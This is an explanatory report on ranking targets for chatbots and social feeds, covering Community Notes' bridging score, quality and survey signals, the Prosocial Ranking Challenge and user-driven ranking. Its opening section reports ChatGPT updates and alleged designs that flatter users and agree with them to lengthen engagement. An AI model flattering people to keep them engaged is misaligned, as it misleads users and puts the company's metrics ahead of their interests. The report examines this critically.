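OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company cited parental controls, break reminders and models suited to the user's age. It also said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The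 states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended.

### Do advertising and subscriptions create different targets?

A chatbot company that sells advertising has a reason to make conversations longer. Suppose each message costs 1 cent to answer and brings in 2 cents from advertisements. A user who sends 500 more messages a month adds $5 to the company's profit. If she pays a fixed subscription and sees no advertisements, the same messages cost the company $5. A company funded by subscriptions should therefore want her to find the chatbot valuable enough to renew, but not to send more messages than that requires.

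That difference may matter for features that prolong conversations. It matters less for flattery, because flattery can also persuade people to come back and keep paying. The April 2025 update suggests that subscriptions don't remove the incentive to flatter. ChatGPT carried no advertisements then, but its staff were already watching return visits, and the flattering version won the A/B test.

A subscription company can also have reasons to want long conversations. According to ArcaMax, Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and make purchases more likely. If that is right, the data or the purchases might be worth more than the extra messages cost to answer.

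Neither the lawsuits nor the reporting on GPT-4o compares a chatbot funded by advertising with one funded by subscriptions, so they can't show whether advertising makes flattery worse. OpenAI's internal documents might show this. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on advertising, sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged. The most useful records would show which metrics OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a new version, and whether those metrics differ between paying users and those who see advertisements.

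## Ranking by agreement across divides and by what users say they value

A chatbot can win a person's thumbs-up by flattering them. Flattery and partisanship work less well if approval counts only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call this bridging, and its best-known use is Community Notes, a programme on X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note to everyone if its score is high enough. Keith Coleman, one of the programme's designers, said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team wanted notes that even people who usually disagree would find helpful.

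### How X scores a note

People tend to approve of notes that suit their own side. The scoring model estimates how much of a note's support comes from shared viewpoints and scores the note on what is left. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position).

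The rater term is higher for people who rate notes generously in general. The software learns the scale of positions from past ratings alone, by looking for the division that best explains who agrees with whom. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the model attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and generosity, so a high note term means that people with different views found the note helpful.

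According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X publishes a note if its term is at least 0.40, its position is within 0.5 of the centre, and it meets some other conditions, such as a minimum ratio of helpful to unhelpful ratings.

Suppose left-wing raters have a position of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and the overall average and rater term add up to 0.3 for every rater. Each rater calls a note helpful or not helpful.

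| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 24 of 30 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| All supporters | 90 of 100 | 48 of 60 |
| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which matches the ratings. For Note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 from both sides. X would publish only Note B, even though Note A has almost twice as many supporters and a higher approval rate. The note term here is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.3, so another thousand left-wing supporters wouldn't help Note A.

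The model also pulls the note term towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this works like giving every note about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score. Note B's term falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 60/69, or 0.43, which is still high enough for the note to appear. With the same mix of opinions but only 20 ratings, the term would be 0.34, which is too low. The note would need 36 ratings to appear.

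### Speed, coverage and sharing

Waiting for ratings keeps X from publishing a note because of a few friendly votes, but it makes the programme slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites an analysis that puts the average delay at 65.7 hours.

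Many unpublished notes may be good enough to publish. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the required score. A third of them would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. But people lose interest in old posts, and 44% of the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

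The need for agreement also limits what the notes cover. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which accurate notes had been proposed. The notes never appeared on 74% of those posts. The Board also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in England. At the height of the riots, only one of their 1,060 posts received a note.

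Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, studied 6,753 posts that received notes between March and June 2023. They compared each post with a weighted mix of posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
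|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The reductions over a post's whole life are smaller because notes arrive late. The overall reduction in reposts is a quarter of the reduction after the note, so about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. If a note worked equally well from the first minute, it would prevent nearly half of all reposts.

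Posts that don't get a note may be less plainly false than those that do, which could distort the comparison. Slaughter and colleagues tested their method by analysing the data as if each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, which makes their estimates more credible.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note sooner if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published, and if it could survive one more hostile rating. In a replay of X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. For notes that both systems published, it was a median of 0.9 hours faster. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, and 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's own. So the rule would increase coverage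 considerably with a small loss of quality, but it would save little time on a typical note.

### Gaming the score

Some people try to manipulate the score. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The account whose claim the note refuted then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and about a day later the note lost its status. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

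Subtler attacks exploit the model itself. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the model places new raters near the centre until it has more data on them, so they look like neutral judges, whose ratings affect a note most. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studied coordinated accounts that fake agreement across the political divide. It covered only the core model, and X has other defences, including waiting periods to gather more ratings and software that detects groups of raters acting together.

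Making one kind of attack harder can make another easier. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the new rule to the existing scoring cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share of chosen notes that five accounts working together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

### When both sides are wrong

Agreement between opponents is a proxy for accuracy, and on some subjects it is a good one. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But two groups that disagree about almost everything can share a prejudice against a third. The Oversight Board warns that this prejudice could become the "bridge" that gets a false note about a minority published, especially if few members of the minority take part.

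The software may also learn the wrong divide. An expert told the Board that in a country split between liberals and conservatives, volunteers might rate notes mainly by whether the posts contain memes or support a football star. The model would then reward agreement between people who like memes and people who don't. Adding more axes could help, and the Board's experts saw no technical obstacle to doing so. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version with two axes to X's data and found that published and rejected notes still differed mainly in the note term.

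These problems matter more as other platforms adopt the method. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and introduce community notes built from X's published code. By September about 6% of proposed notes had appeared. YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar features. The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries at war or with a history of organised disinformation campaigns. In its June 2026 response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta said it was still considering expansion beyond the United States.

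### Quality scores and the two-year test

A platform can also use diverse approval to rank ordinary posts and comments. In 2020 Facebook found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience were much better than those that appealed to one side. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists diverse approval among several kinds of quality score, which rate the item itself and are the same for every viewer. Such scores can also come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or simple rules. The paper came from the same workshop of 18 experts whose views on surveys Milli and colleagues relied on.

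The best evidence that quality scores help retention comes from a Facebook experiment that removed some of them from a random group's feeds. Clickbait and pages full of advertisements benefited most. After a month, people in this group were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A normal two-week A/B test would have made removing the scores look beneficial. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but recovered within three months.

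Smaller changes, such as filtering out stale items, can also help. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a feed whose users rarely reported out-of-date items, so the team measured staleness by rating samples of items from each test group. In a two-month experiment, the filter reduced the rate at which people dismissed posts by 0.16% and raised positive engagement by 0.26%.

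### Predicting what people would say

Platforms can also ask users whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, as YouTube does to measure valued watchtime. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by users' predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

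The effect on retention is less certain. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not all surveys did, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. People's satisfaction with a whole platform is even harder to change. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%.

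Few people answer surveys, so a platform that wants to rank by survey answers must predict nearly all of them. It has to do this largely from users' behaviour, which the survey was supposed to improve on as a measure of what they value. Netflix's early recommender had a similar problem because few users gave star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases instead.

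Predictions of how users would answer survey questions about posts are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts that the model scores two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in users' actual answers. A weak prediction can still slightly improve billions of rankings, but it can also bring back the incentives that the survey was meant to remove.

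Suppose 70% of people who finish an article say it was worth their time, compared with 40% of those who don't. If 30% of readers finish, the model predicts that 49% of all readers will say so (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%). The publisher then moves the promised answer to the last paragraph, and 60% finish. The model now predicts 58%, although the article is no better. New survey responses would eventually show that finishing an article is a weaker sign that readers value it, but publishers might by then have found another way to inflate the prediction.

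The wording of the question also matters. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and people often give a four or five on a five-point scale, so the answers don't separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once offered mostly favourable answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding", which could help distinguish the two.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared several new targets in one experiment. They chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds. The table shows the effect on polarisation, measured by combining people's feelings towards each party with how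 comfortable they are having friends in it.

| Ranking | What it changed | Polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Promoted posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Bridging without toxicity | Also demoted insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | No clear effect |
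| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | No clear effect |
| Added news | Inserted news from 95 credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even among people who received extra news.

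Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. The changes were small, but time spent is only a partial guide to retention, and X could earn less from that time if the new posts suited advertisers less well.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this. Both came from accounts people didn't follow, and they may have been unpleasant or displaced posts people valued. So a ranking can make people somewhat less hostile to their opponents while giving them a feed they like less.

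Diverse approval, the ranking closest to Community Notes, had no clear effect on polarisation and significantly reduced time on X. It used a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would value, whereas Community Notes relies on ratings from real people. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a feed built on real cross-party approval would work.

The fall in polarisation was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and nothing had changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All five rankings pointed in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Dropout was also high, though similar in every group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey.

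Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made such a change for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones and publishers had no reason to adapt to it. Facebook's experience suggests that publishers would adapt, but they might also learn to imitate the signs of compassion or reasoning that the software detects.

### Missions that need more than one number

Choosing what to optimise for is harder for a public broadcaster than for a company that wants people to come back. The BBC's mission is to inform, educate and entertain, and a programme can do one of these well without the others. Suppose a documentary scores 9 for informing and 3 for entertaining, and a comedy scores 2 and 9. With equal weights, the documentary ranks higher, by 12 to 11. If entertainment counts one and a half times as much, the comedy ranks higher, by 15.5 to 13.5. The broadcaster can't work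 out from viewing data which weighting fits its mission.

One alternative is to keep the measures separate. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a news publisher that did this when it tested personalised recommendations. It tracked readers' loyalty and scrolling, the diversity of articles, how much of its output readers saw, and how far they favoured popular stories. Separate measures make it easier to notice when diversity falls as clicks rise. Editors still have to decide which measure matters more when they conflict.

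### Letting users choose

A platform could leave that decision to each user. Most already offer some controls, but Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few percent of people use them, apart from following accounts. The default makes a large difference. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

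Easier controls would help somewhat. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by steps such as putting one on every post. Some workshop participants thought an AI assistant could let people describe the feed they want in ordinary language, but others doubted that people who don't use buttons would write a description. Researchers have also built tools that run outside the platform. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

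Such tools need access to the feed, and somebody else controls that access. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, draw a lesson from ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions work in its Chrome browser. The redesign made ad blockers less powerful by limiting how they could filter web pages, but it didn't ban them. Firefox kept the older method. A platform or browser company could similarly limit software that reorders feeds without forbidding it, and could have a legitimate security reason.

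### Up-rating on other people's behalf

Users can also change a ranking without the platform's permission by coordinating what they click. Readers on TikTok have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommender systems, 32 of whom said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

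Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically how this can work. Their recommender can learn only the strongest patterns in the data, so it misses the tastes of a minority and shows them popular items. As a simplified example, suppose it needs at least 200 interactions with a kind of book to learn that some readers like it. A site has 900 mainstream readers and 300 who want niche books. The system doesn't learn the niche taste and recommends bestsellers to everyone, so only the 900 engage. Then 250 mainstream readers each click on a niche book they don't personally want, which gives the system enough data to start recommending niche books to the 300 readers who enjoy them.

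Once those 300 engage too, the total rises from 900 interactions to 1,450, including the 250 clicks made in protest. The platform gains from a campaign against its own algorithm, and the protest clicks are counted as demand. The campaign must be strong enough to work, but if mainstream readers click on too many niche books, the system may misclassify them as niche readers and give them worse recommendations.

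The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted and hardly changed overall accuracy. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books took part, far more than most real campaigns could recruit. A network of fake accounts could use the same method to promote something nobody wants.

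### Who chooses the values

All of these targets require someone to decide what counts as good. Even when a platform surveys its users, staff choose the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

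One reply is that ranking by engagement is a choice of values too. Gamba and colleagues call a platform's choice of metric "a political choice embedded in a loss function". A loss function is the formula that a model learns to optimise. This counters the view that clicks are a neutral measure, but it doesn't settle who should choose the metric instead of the platform.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, suggest involving more of the people affected. They started from earlier lists of values, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and discussed them at a workshop with people from universities, companies and civil society. The final list has about 30 values, among them privacy, entertainment, tolerance and tradition. The organisers had expected almost everyone at the workshop to be based in the United States, as they were, so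 they added ideas from African philosophy and other traditions. Reading about these traditions is still a poor substitute for asking people who belong to them what they value.

They don't claim that the list is universal or that its values are compatible. Free expression can conflict with safety, and what suits viewers may not suit video creators. For example, they ask whether a platform that detects someone's eating disorder should refuse to show her the dieting videos she wants. A ranking based on her stated preferences would include those videos, though one based on her health might not.

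Stray and his co-authors on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge defend their choice of values more narrowly. They say they want to make political conflict constructive, without eliminating it or imposing consensus, and that they used existing measures of hostility and empathy. But a voter who thinks the other party is dangerous may not want a feed designed to make her like it more. Participants in their experiment had agreed to take part, whereas a platform could make the same change for all its users without asking them.
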